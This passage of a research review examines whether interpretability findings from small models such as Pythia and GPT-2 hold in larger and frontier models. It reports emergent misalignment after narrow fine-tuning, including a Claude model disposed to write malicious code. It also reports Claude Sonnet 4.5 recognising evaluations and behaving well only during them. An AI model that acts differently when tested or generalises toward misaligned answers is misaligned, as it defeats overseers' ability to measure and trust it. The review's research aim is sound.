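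Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked during training and their accuracy dropped suddenly. To see when the problems began, the researchers summarized each checkpoint using statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and variance, and fitted a statistical model that sorts checkpoints into five states. The stable runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers skipped one state and later returned to an earlier one. The outliers departed from the usual order long before their accuracy dropped.

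A sorting model fitted only to the runs at 31, 70 or 160 million parameters could also identify the two bad runs at 410 million, but one fitted at 14 million could not. Small models can therefore help predict the behavior of a larger one, but this evidence is limited. There were only ten runs at the largest size, two of which account for most of the variation. The prediction also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which time stopping a bad run saves little compute. Because both failures occurred at the largest size, these runs can't show whether they were bad luck or the start of a trend.

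### The timing of previous-token heads

Trott tracked previous-token heads in runs from this set. The original models were all trained on the same text in the same order, so a mechanism could have appeared at the same time in each of them because of the text they were trained on at that point. In the new runs the order differs, but the heads still emerged near step 1,000, so the order of the text can't explain the shared timing.

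Trott fitted a single curve to the strongest previous-token head in every model at every checkpoint, with the logarithm of the training step as the only predictor. The curve had an $R^2$ of 0.95, so the training step accounts for 95% of the variation, leaving 5% for model size, random seed and everything else. On this curve, the onset of previous-token heads falls between steps 512 and 2,000.

The fit is less remarkable than it looks, because most of the 16 checkpoints are from step 1,000 or earlier and only three are from step 50,000 or later. A curve that starts low, rises near step 1,000 and stays high will therefore fit well even if the models differ in between. Trott found that the rise is earlier and steeper in larger models, but these differences, though real, are small compared with the shared pattern.

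The experiment tested two of Trott's five kinds of correspondence between mechanisms, timing and position, and timing agreed much better. The developmental curves of two runs had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes. Position varied even between runs of the same size. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4. There was some sign of a peak in the middle layers across sizes.

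The training schedule may also explain the shared timing. In all 50 runs, Pythia's learning rate rises during roughly the first 1,400 steps and then falls, and van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' representations changed fastest around the end of that rise. Anthropic's models formed induction heads after training on a similar amount of text, which suggests a more general cause, but two groups of models are too few to settle the question.

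### Features that come and go

A crosscoder can follow features that nobody chose in advance, whereas studying attention heads or using probes reveals only what researchers already know to look for. It learns one dictionary for several checkpoints together, with a separate set of directions for each, so feature 500 at one checkpoint is still feature 500 at the next. SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint would number and divide the features differently.

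Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model. They studied subject-verb agreement. For each feature, they estimated the effect $E_c$ that removing it at checkpoint $c$ would have on the choice between the right and wrong verb, and then computed

$$\frac{|E_c|}{\sum_{c'}|E_{c'}|}$$

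If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, its shares of the total are 50%, 25% and 25%, so it matters most at the first checkpoint.

Pythia 1B's accuracy on the task rose from near chance after 128 million tokens to more than 90% after 4 billion, and then stayed there. Its features kept changing, which accuracy alone would not have shown. In general, detectors for particular tokens gave way to features for grammatical categories. For example, a feature that responds to the word piece "-ans", as in "vans", had 53% of its total effect across three checkpoints at 1 billion tokens and only 15% at 286 billion. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last of these checkpoints.

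OLMo 1B's training run used 3 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Pythia's. Accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until the end, and more abstract features continued to appear. The last Pythia checkpoint may therefore resemble an early stage of a modern model more than a finished one. In BLOOM 1B, some features for single languages merged into features shared by several, mainly among languages in Latin script. Researchers can't study this in Pythia because its training text is in English.

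These results depend on hand-labelled features and approximate estimates of each feature's effect. Bayazit and colleagues found features from early checkpoints harder to interpret, which could exaggerate the contrast between early and late checkpoints. Training one crosscoder on three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model took about 12 hours on a data-centre GPU, and the researchers expect difficulties with models above 7 billion parameters.

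Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of tool in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* and found that most features begin to form around one point in training, and that more complex ones follow. They describe this as a statistical learning phase followed by a feature learning phase.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, examined seven checkpoints each of Pythia 70M, 1B and 12B, the largest Pythia model. For each concept, such as "cat", they found the neurons whose activity best separates sentences about it from other sentences. They then checked whether concepts that people judge similar share more of these neurons. At the end of training, the correlation with human judgements was 0.70, 0.77 and 0.79 in the three models, compared with 0.84 between people. The match appeared early in training at all three sizes.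 The neurons also reflected categories. In the 12B model, 42% of the neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also neurons for "animal".

### When the output lags behind

Many studies date an ability by the first checkpoint at which the model gives the right answer. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, show that this date can be too late. The model's last step multiplies its final hidden state $h$ by a matrix with one row for each token, which they call the readout. Training changes the readout too. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model prefers "are" to "is" if

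$$h\cdot(w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}}) > 0$$

where each $w$ is the token's row. Suppose $h$ is (1, 2) and the difference between the rows is (−1, 0.2). The result is −0.6, and the model says "is". If later training changes the difference to (−0.2, 0.5), the same $h$ gives 0.8 and the right answer. The hidden state contained the necessary information all along.

At step 1,000, the hidden state of Pythia 1B favours "is" when decoded with that checkpoint's readout but "are" when decoded with the finished model's readout. He and colleagues also found that linear probes could read the subject's number from the hidden states of Pythia 1B and 6.9B before the models' own outputs reflected it. In Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, the readout reorganised mainly between steps 512 and 1,600. In OLMo 2 7B, which has a different design and training recipe, this also happened within the first few percent of training.

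That window contains the onset of previous-token heads and many other early changes. This problem does not affect Trott's dates, which come from attention patterns, or the probe results from the 50 runs. The name-mover dates from the Pythia circuit study are less reliable. That study scored heads by their effect on the output, so a head could have started working before the readout made its effect visible.

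He and colleagues then trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the readout learned. Faster learning made the readout develop sooner and closed the gap between what the hidden states encoded and what the model answered, but hardly changed the final loss. Models that end up about equally good can therefore reach the same milestone at different times.

### How far the results reach upward

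Several newer suites fill some of Pythia's gaps, but none fills them all. OLMo uses more modern designs and far more training text. Stanford's ten GPT-2 runs have about 600 checkpoints each but cover only two model sizes, the larger with 355 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a model with the Llama 2 7B design. These would be a much better test of how chance affects training at a realistic size, but their checkpoints are not public. Among the repeated runs described here, the largest publicly available models have 410 million parameters.

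Evidence from private models is scarcer still. In an online discussion of how Pythia's weights change during training, a researcher with access to private models commented that similar analyses of those models had given similar results, with mostly smooth changes. The comment was informal, gave no figures or model sizes, and concerned statistics of the weights rather than mechanisms, so it supports little more than an expectation of some resemblance.

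Another difficulty is that very small models depend heavily on their training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters using many random combinations of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four random combinations would give a 28% chance of at least one near-best result in the smaller model and a 73% chance in the larger one.

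The 50 Pythia runs varied the seeds but kept the settings for each size fixed, so a difference between Pythia 14M and 410M might come partly from how well EleutherAI's settings suited each. Larger models seem less sensitive to poor settings, which is encouraging. But Lourie and colleagues measured loss, and the readout experiment shows that timing can shift when loss doesn't. I don't expect a timing such as step 1,000 to hold in a frontier model, whose developer has probably changed the batch size, the schedule and much else.

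### What happens after pretraining

Pythia's checkpoints cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers then train chat models on example conversations and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the quality of its own outputs. Refusals and long written reasoning depend heavily on this later training. Pretraining checkpoints may show when the features used in these behaviours first appear, but they can't show whether reinforcement learning reuses those features, builds new ones or changes how the model acts on them. There is also no reason to expect the early milestones of pretraining to have counterparts in reinforcement learning.

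Researchers have mostly approached the question by comparing a model before and after further training. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) trained a crosscoder on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model to find features that affect when the model writes "wait", a word that often marks a change of mind in written reasoning. This comparison can show what differs between the two models, but not when the difference arose. DeepSeek trained the distilled model on text from a larger reasoning model, so the comparison also doesn't directly show the effects of reinforcement learning.

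To judge whether a feature belongs to one model or is shared, researchers usually compare the length of its direction in each model. If the lengths are 1 in the base model and 3 in the later one, the later model accounts for three quarters of the total. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) warns that the usual penalty on feature activity, which the "wait" study used, can distort these lengths and make a shared feature look like two separate ones.

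### Levels reached

| Level | Largest model | What held |
|---|---|---|
| The method works | Pythia 12B for memorisation and concept neurons, OLMo 2 7B for the readout | Researchers could compare checkpoints and interpret the changes |
| The same kind of component or feature exists | Pythia 12B for concept neurons, Pythia 410M for previous-token heads | Both appear early in training at every size tested |
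| The same explanation holds | OLMo 1B, in part | Token detectors give way to grammatical features, over a longer period than in Pythia 1B |
| The same numbers hold | Pythia 410M, in part | Previous-token heads form near step 1,000, but larger models develop them slightly earlier and more sharply |

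## Findings made first in frontier models and then sought in small ones

Researchers made most of the findings so far in small models and then looked for them in larger ones. Three recent findings were made first in frontier models. Some Claude models can detect a concept researchers have inserted into their activations. Claude models also appear to keep intermediate results in a form closely tied to words. GPT-4o misbehaves on all kinds of requests after training on one narrow task. Attempts to repeat these findings in open models give some idea of what researchers would have missed by studying only small ones.

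### Detecting an injected concept

When a chat model describes its internal state, it may only be imitating what people write about such things. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a description can depend on the state itself. The experiment has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations on a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a vector for the concept.
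2. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the vector to the residual stream while the model answers.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injection and names the right concept, and if the report comes before the first mention of the concept.

The order matters in the last step because injecting a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread", and a model that had already written the word could infer the injection from its own text.

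Lindsey tested nine Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1, a frontier model at the time (2025), succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and Opus 4 did about as well. The other models succeeded less often, and their success rates did not closely follow their general ability. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one.

Injecting the vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not produce more yes answers, which suggests that they had not simply made the model more inclined to say yes. But the ability depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it appeared to have detected the concept in two of 50 answers. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and makes no claim about subjective experience.

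### The same test in open models

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment in the open models Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and OLMo 3.1 32B. With suitable prompts, Gemma and Qwen detected injections at moderate rates with no false positives, and Qwen, the larger of the two, detected more. The best layer in Gemma was 37 of 62, close to the best position in Opus 4.1, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model.

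The table shows how much Gemma's results depend on its later training. The figures for the two chat versions come from a weaker injection than the one that works best in Gemma.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Claims an injection when there is one | Claims an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Base | About 40% | 42% |
| Chat | 11% | 0% |
| Chat, with the refusal direction removed | 64% | 7% |

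The base model says yes about as often whether or not a concept has been injected, so it detects nothing. The chat model is usually right when it says yes, but it misses most injections. Removing its refusal direction (described by Arditi and colleagues) lets it detect many more, and raises the share of trials in which it also names the right concept from 5% to 24%. Chat training apparently teaches models to deny having thoughts, which hides part of their ability to detect injections.

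OLMo's developer published checkpoints from each stage of its later training, so the researchers could find out when the ability appears. After the stage in which OLMo learned to imitate example answers, it claimed injections more often when there were none. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After DPO, OLMo's detection rate was about 10 percentage points above its false-positive rate. This difference came from training rather than size, because OLMo had 32 billion parameters throughout.

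In Gemma, the researchers traced detection to two groups of features. "Gate" features favour the answer "No" by default. "Evidence carrier" features, in layers soon after the injection, respond to the disturbance and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these suppress largely the same gates. This resembles how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles known names, where recognising a name suppresses features for declining to answer. Lindsey did not identify a mechanism in Opus, so nobody yet knows whether Opus works the same way as Gemma.

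None of these three models is small by the 10-billion-parameter standard. The researchers also removed the refusal direction from four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and saw similar gains in detection, so the evidence barely covers small models. GPT-2 small and Pythia have never had preference training. If much larger base models fail the test, GPT-2 small and Pythia almost certainly would too, and someone who studied only those two would have had no reason to suspect the ability exists.

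### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which of a model's internal representations it could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they computed

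$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of numbers that describes how a small change in the residual stream at token $t$ affects the final residual stream at the same or a later token $t'$. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The older logit lens omits $J_\ell$ and treats a middle layer as if it were the last one.

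When the model is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant" in the activations, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (all released in 2025). This extends the Dallas experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also swapped an unstated intermediate step.

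The researchers call the part of an activation that they can build from a few of these word directions the J-space. It never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variance. To test whether it has a special role, they found a direction for each intermediate step without using the lens and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which had most of the variance, did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the relevant J-space values fixed.

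The J-space also matters for some tasks and not others. Sonnet 4.5 normally identifies the language of a Spanish passage correctly. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain has a small shared store that many specialised processes can read, but they do not claim that Claude has the brain's full architecture.

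Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions the lens favours. The lens amplifies a direction $v$ of length 1 by

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a\,\rho_\tau\,\rho_c$$

where $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer, $\rho_\tau$ measures how steady that effect is across later tokens, and $\rho_c$ how consistent it is across texts. Both $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ lie between 0 and 1. A direction with $a=2$ and both values at 0.9 scores 1.62. One with twice the effect but a consistency of only 0.2 across texts scores 0.72. The variance of the activations does not enter the formula, so the J-space's small share of variance is weak evidence that it is a special store. The swaps are much better evidence. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether it is a global workspace.

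### Looking for the workspace in open models

Anthropic published the paper with outside reviews. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Nanda reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, done with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. The lens took little effort to build, and 25 short texts were enough to build it.

| Test | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
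|---|---|
| Swapping the word that the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Keeping a concept active while copying other text | Moderate success |
| Dividing the layers into distinct bands | Similar to Claude, but less clean |
| Multilingual prompts and typos | Replicated |
| Two-step factual recall | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
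| Planning a rhyme, and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated. That seems generous, since two-step recall provides some of the best evidence in Claude but is less convincing in Qwen. In Claude, swapping the intermediate step takes effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, as it should if the model first finds the country and then its capital. In Qwen, swapping "France" may have worked only because its direction resembles the one for "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to require a separate step, and that the rhyme and arithmetic tests failed because of experimental mistakes or Qwen's weaker abilities. The Qwen results provide much less evidence for a workspace than the Claude results do, though they don't show that Qwen lacks one.

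Evidence from small open models is thinner still. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a broad division between early and late layers in the geometry of the word directions in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, visible even with a lens built from a single prompt. This finding doesn't show what the model uses the directions for. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial, reports success on all six of its tests in a 0.8-billion-parameter model, but it only read words from the activations and did no swaps. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, the largest of which is a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Its staff noticed that swaps in smaller models easily have too strong an effect, and that changing fewer layers helps.

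The Jacobian lens did worst on GPT-2 small. A self-described beginner informally tested how well it and the logit lens recovered the model's own next word. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It was also worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead. These results are little evidence about a workspace, because the logit lens is unusually good on GPT-2 and the test did not cover hidden intermediate steps. But a researcher who had tried the Jacobian lens only on GPT-2 small, the field's usual model, would probably have dropped it.

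### Emergent misalignment

Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on one narrow task, the model also behaved badly on unrelated requests. Others later reproduced the effect in small open models.

Syed's models of 1 to 3 billion parameters show a limited form of the effect. They put unwanted code into their answers, which is a narrower fault than general bad behaviour because they were repeating what they had just learned.

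*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured a broader form of emergent misalignment in three models, each fine-tuned on one subject: medicine, finance or sports. Each model answered 168 prompts from outside its training subject eight times. The models gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time.

The study also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each model towards the misaligned answer in 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. The average shift in relative log-likelihood was 0.45 for the medical model, 0.47 for the finance model and 0.41 for the sports model. The medical model had written the answers, but the other two moved towards them about as far. Training on different subjects therefore seems to push models' outputs in a common direction, though the models could prefer the same answers for different internal reasons.

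Evidence about those internal reasons is mixed. Nanda suspects that emergent misalignment has an easily found linear direction. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens on a Claude model disposed to write malicious code and found the words "secretly" and "trick". But Syed's directions did not transfer convincingly from one small model to another, and outsiders can't check whether any of them matches one in GPT-4o.

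### Absent, weaker or untested

These three findings leave small open models in quite different positions.

| Finding | Status in small open models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an injected concept | Probably absent in base models | Base models with 27 and 32 billion parameters fail the test |
| The same, after chat training | Barely tested | The smallest chat models tested had 8 billion parameters |
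| Words visible through the Jacobian lens | Present in part | Readouts worked at 0.8 billion parameters, but the logit lens did better in GPT-2 |
| Hidden steps that swaps can change | Only informal evidence | The most detailed replication used a 27-billion-parameter model, with weaker results than in Claude |
| Emergent misalignment | Present | Researchers have reproduced it, and a narrow form appears at 1 to 3 billion parameters |
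| A shared internal cause of emergent misalignment | Unsettled | Directions mapped between small models were little better than random ones |

Smaller Claude models also show weaker effects. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest success rate on the two-step swaps, and larger Claude models were generally better at keeping a concept active while copying text. So the weak results in Qwen may be due to lower ability rather than a different design.

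### Training a smaller model to show the effect

Defenders of small models can argue that an effect which seems absent may only need training to bring it out. Gemma 3 27B provides evidence for this. A single vector was trained to improve the model's introspective reports when added to its activations. It raised detection by 75 percentage points and correct naming by 55 points on concepts that were not in the training examples, with no increase in false positives. One vector has far too few parameters to create a detection mechanism from nothing, so Gemma must already have had most of it. Emergent misalignment supports the argument even better, because GPT-4o also needed fine-tuning to show it, which makes a small model with similar training a fair counterpart.

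The reply has a serious limit, however. The researchers knew what to train for because Lindsey had already found the ability in Claude. Researchers working only on small models would have had no obvious reason to train for it. Gemma 3 27B is also much larger than a small model, and the same vector might have no effect in a model that lacks the mechanism.

Nanda also warns that a model trained to have a particular fault may represent the topic of its training data all the time. Other researchers compared fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with their originals, and could identify the topic from activations on the first few tokens of random text. A direction that seems to explain misalignment in such a model may therefore partly represent medicine or insecure code, and researchers would have to rule that out before looking for the same direction in a frontier model.

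## Why some findings carried over and others did not

The cases suggest four reasons why a finding might hold or fail in a larger model. Some tasks are so close to ordinary next-word prediction that models of every size can do them. Models may converge on similar internal representations. Models also differ in architecture, and later training gives chat models behaviours that small base models lack. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and few studies have varied one while holding the others fixed.

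### Tasks that small models already do well

The findings that carried over best concern simple patterns in ordinary text. Attention heads that find an earlier match and copy what followed it appear in models as small as two layers and as large as 66 billion parameters. The main steps of the name circuit are the same in Pythia models from 160M to 2.8B parameters. The larger Pythia models do that task no better than Pythia 160M, so another method would have improved their results little.

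This explanation also fits some of the failures. Large models are much better than small ones at learning a task from examples in a prompt, and Yin and Steinhardt found that different attention heads are responsible at different sizes. GPT-2 small recalls few facts, while Llama 3.1 8B recalls many. When a prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, adjusting a few heads controlled whether it answered with the learned fact or the prompt's version in GPT-2 small, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. As a rough rule, an explanation tends to carry over if small models already do the task about as well as large ones, and is less reliable if ability keeps growing with size.

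The rule comes from a few cases examined in hindsight, and it has exceptions. GPT-2 small and Pythia both do the name task well, but copy suppression hurts the answer in one and helps it in the other. The accounts of how Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-J add have a lot in common, even though Llama is much better at addition.

### Whether models converge

Trott mentioned the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that larger models represent the world in increasingly similar ways. Armstrong and colleagues transferred refusal directions between models, which gives the hypothesis some support. But two models could represent a question in the same way and still answer it by different methods.

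In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested this on 14 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and repeated part of the study on two models with about 70 billion. They used 800 questions on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. For each question, they recorded the activations at the last token before the model began its answer.

Their main measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of questions:

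$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Each row of $X$ holds one model's activations for one question, minus their average over all questions, and $Y$ holds the same for the other model. The bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose each model had only one activation, and three questions gave 1, 0 and −1 in model A and 2, 0 and −2 in model B. Their CKA is 1 because the questions have the same relative positions in both models. If the questions gave 1, −2 and 1 in model C, it would have the same activation for the two questions that are furthest apart in model A, and its CKA with model A would be 0.

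Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Across the 91 pairs of models, CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode a question similarly but produce the answer differently. They therefore expect findings about processing the input, such as induction heads and factual recall, to carry over, but not findings about reasoning in late layers.

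There are several reasons to doubt this conclusion:

- Untrained models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, so the 0.875 may owe more to the transformer design than to anything the models learned.
- The same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate analysis, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.
- A probe might predict correctness from how hard a question looks, long before the model settles on an answer, so the dividing point may not mark a decision.
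- The last layers prepare the model's next word. Two models that reason alike could score low because one is about to write "The" and the other "Let's".
- The comparison of early and late layers covers no model above 14 billion parameters.

The proposed boundary also fits the earlier cases poorly. Name mover heads act in the last quarter of GPT-2 small's layers and directly change the output, yet they also appear in Pythia. Factual recall should carry over if the boundary is right, but the results have been mixed.

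Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on questions most of them got wrong. The models' similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.897 on questions that at most four of the 14 models answered correctly and 0.830 on those that at least ten did. Including the two largest models left the gap about the same. This result also counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which models converge because they all learn the truth about the world and so should be most alike on questions they get right.

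Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike. They proposed this only after seeing the results, but it would explain why descriptions of addition in GPT-J, Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku are similar.

The researchers also tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was right about another's 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the questions used. These results give little evidence that a shared representation of correctness drives the answers. For refusal, however, directions transferred from one model changed another model's behavior.

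According to Barez and colleagues, detailed findings should transfer readily if models share both their methods and their representations, but if models share only general methods, even a complete account of one model might not explain another.

### Differences in architecture

Older models such as GPT-2 and Pythia use multi-head attention, where every head has its own keys and values. Many newer ones use grouped-query attention, where several heads share them. Usama and Chang tested whether this difference affects how much a model depends on single heads. In six models, they set the output of one head at a time to zero, at three depths, and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. The table gives the result for the most influential head in each model.

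| Model | Attention type given by Usama and Chang | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Multi-head | 63.3% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Multi-head | 46.7% |
| Gemma 1 2B | Multi-head | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Multi-head | 43.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Grouped-query | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Grouped-query | 20.0% |

Usama and Chang conclude that single heads matter far more in the older multi-head design than in grouped-query attention, so findings from older models may not carry over to newer ones. But they appear to have mislabeled two Qwen models as multi-head. Venkatesh lists the whole Qwen2.5 family as grouped-query and reports that the 1.5B model has 12 query heads sharing two sets of keys and values. Counting both Qwen models as grouped-query gives a range of 20% to 63% for the grouped-query models and 43% to 47% for the multi-head models, which leaves no clear difference. The samples are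 also tiny, as a result of 20% is six answers out of 30. Usama and Chang acknowledge that removing a whole head disrupts a model broadly, so the figures measure a head's general importance rather than its role in finding the right answer.

Venkatesh's own experiments suggest the opposite. To do 80% of the possible damage on repeated random tokens, he had to remove 22 heads from Pythia 1.4B and 28 from Pythia 6.9B, but only two to six from the Qwen2.5 models. For facts that every model in a family got right, he had to remove between 50 and 135 heads from Pythia and one from Qwen2.5. The most important heads also differed between easy and hard facts in Pythia, but not in Qwen2.5.

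The two studies intervene differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Usama and Chang silence one head, whereas Venkatesh removes values that a whole group of heads shares. The second intervention does more damage in a grouped-query model even if the model solves the task the same way as Pythia. Venkatesh says that settling the matter would require models trained alike except for the type of attention.

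Unlike GPT-2 small, many recent models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues point out that patching a value in one layer can change which experts the model uses in later layers. A researcher then can't easily separate the effect of the patched value from the effect of the different experts. A layer can have from eight to more than 256 experts, so there are also far more possible circuits to search.

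Coarser methods, such as steering and knowledge editing, seem to transfer better to new architectures. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted both, with varying success, even to models that are not transformers. Differences in architecture therefore explain failures to carry over better for detailed circuits than for directions.

### Behaviour that comes from later training

Some findings can't carry over from small base models because those models lack the behaviour being studied. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's usual tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for being under evaluation, the rate rose to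 about 8%.

Work on GPT-2 small could not have revealed this behaviour, but an ordinary method worked. The team computed the direction from a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. SAEs did no better, which matches the steering comparisons on Gemma 2. This is only one case, but it suggests that a finding about which methods work can carry over from small open models to a frontier model that behaves very differently.

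Later training can also make a method stop working. Activation patching, for example, usually measures the effect on a single next token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. It also picks each token partly at random, so the same question can lead to different reasoning each time. Google DeepMind says standard techniques often fail in this setting.

However, base models may have more of these abilities than their answers suggest. In a project that Google DeepMind supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model's predictions with its base model's, token by token, and found them mostly similar. The large differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders a step. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model was decent at reconsidering too.

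They then let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Reasoning training seems to have taught the model when to use an ability it largely had already. If that is common, mechanisms found in a base model could still explain much of what its reasoning version does. But this applies only to abilities the base model has, and GPT-2 small can't do most of what frontier models do.

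### Which results get published

The published cases are not a fair sample of possible findings. Researchers choose tasks that small models can do, because a model that fails a task gives them nothing to explain. As the first explanation predicts, these are also the tasks on which larger models are most likely to work in the same way. Later studies then tend to build on the same cases. Venkatesh, for example, chose his three types of circuit because earlier literature supported them, and he leaves open whether his results apply to deception or other behaviour that matters for safety.

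Researchers also select examples within each study. They often keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, and the attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues published for Claude 3.5 Haiku all come from cases where the method worked.

Failed replications may also go unpublished. Suppose 20 teams look for a known circuit in a larger model, and half of them find it. If eight of the successful teams publish and only two of the others do, readers will see a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Nobody knows how large this effect is in interpretability research. It may be smaller for famous findings, because a result that contradicts one is worth publishing. The studies that questioned findings about induction heads and about the competition between facts and copying were both made public. A small failed project on a little-known circuit is much more likely to go unpublished.

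### Where researchers stand

After the Chinchilla study, Nanda wrote that he felt "mildly more optimistic" that a focus on small models was "just fine", mainly because experiments on them give much faster feedback. He also guessed that circuits are messy at every scale, so researchers would lose little by studying them in small models, where the work is easier. This was a personal guess about one study, and he did not claim that explanations from small models would hold in large ones.

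Nanda's later view is more critical. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from the Google DeepMind team he leads, gives GPT-2 small as an example of a model too far from the frontier to be a good default. The team worries that researchers who use such models end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It still thinks small models can support great projects, but wants a more convincing case for using them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk given the day after the post appeared, he added that the work on Sonnet 4.5 had become possible only recently, with much more capable models.

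Nanda still sees value in research that needs little compute. In his guide for newcomers, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), he writes that people can learn the field on their own with "short feedback loops and modest compute". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described himself as a convert to probes, which are simple and need little computing power. He has mainly changed his view of which models and problems deserve the effort.

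In effect, Google DeepMind also expects methods to carry over much more often than explanations. It argues that most facts about a model very different from future systems are of little direct use, but that studying the model can show which methods work. For example, it values the discovery of features for known names in Gemma more as evidence that SAEs can reveal something unexpected than as a finding about invented answers.

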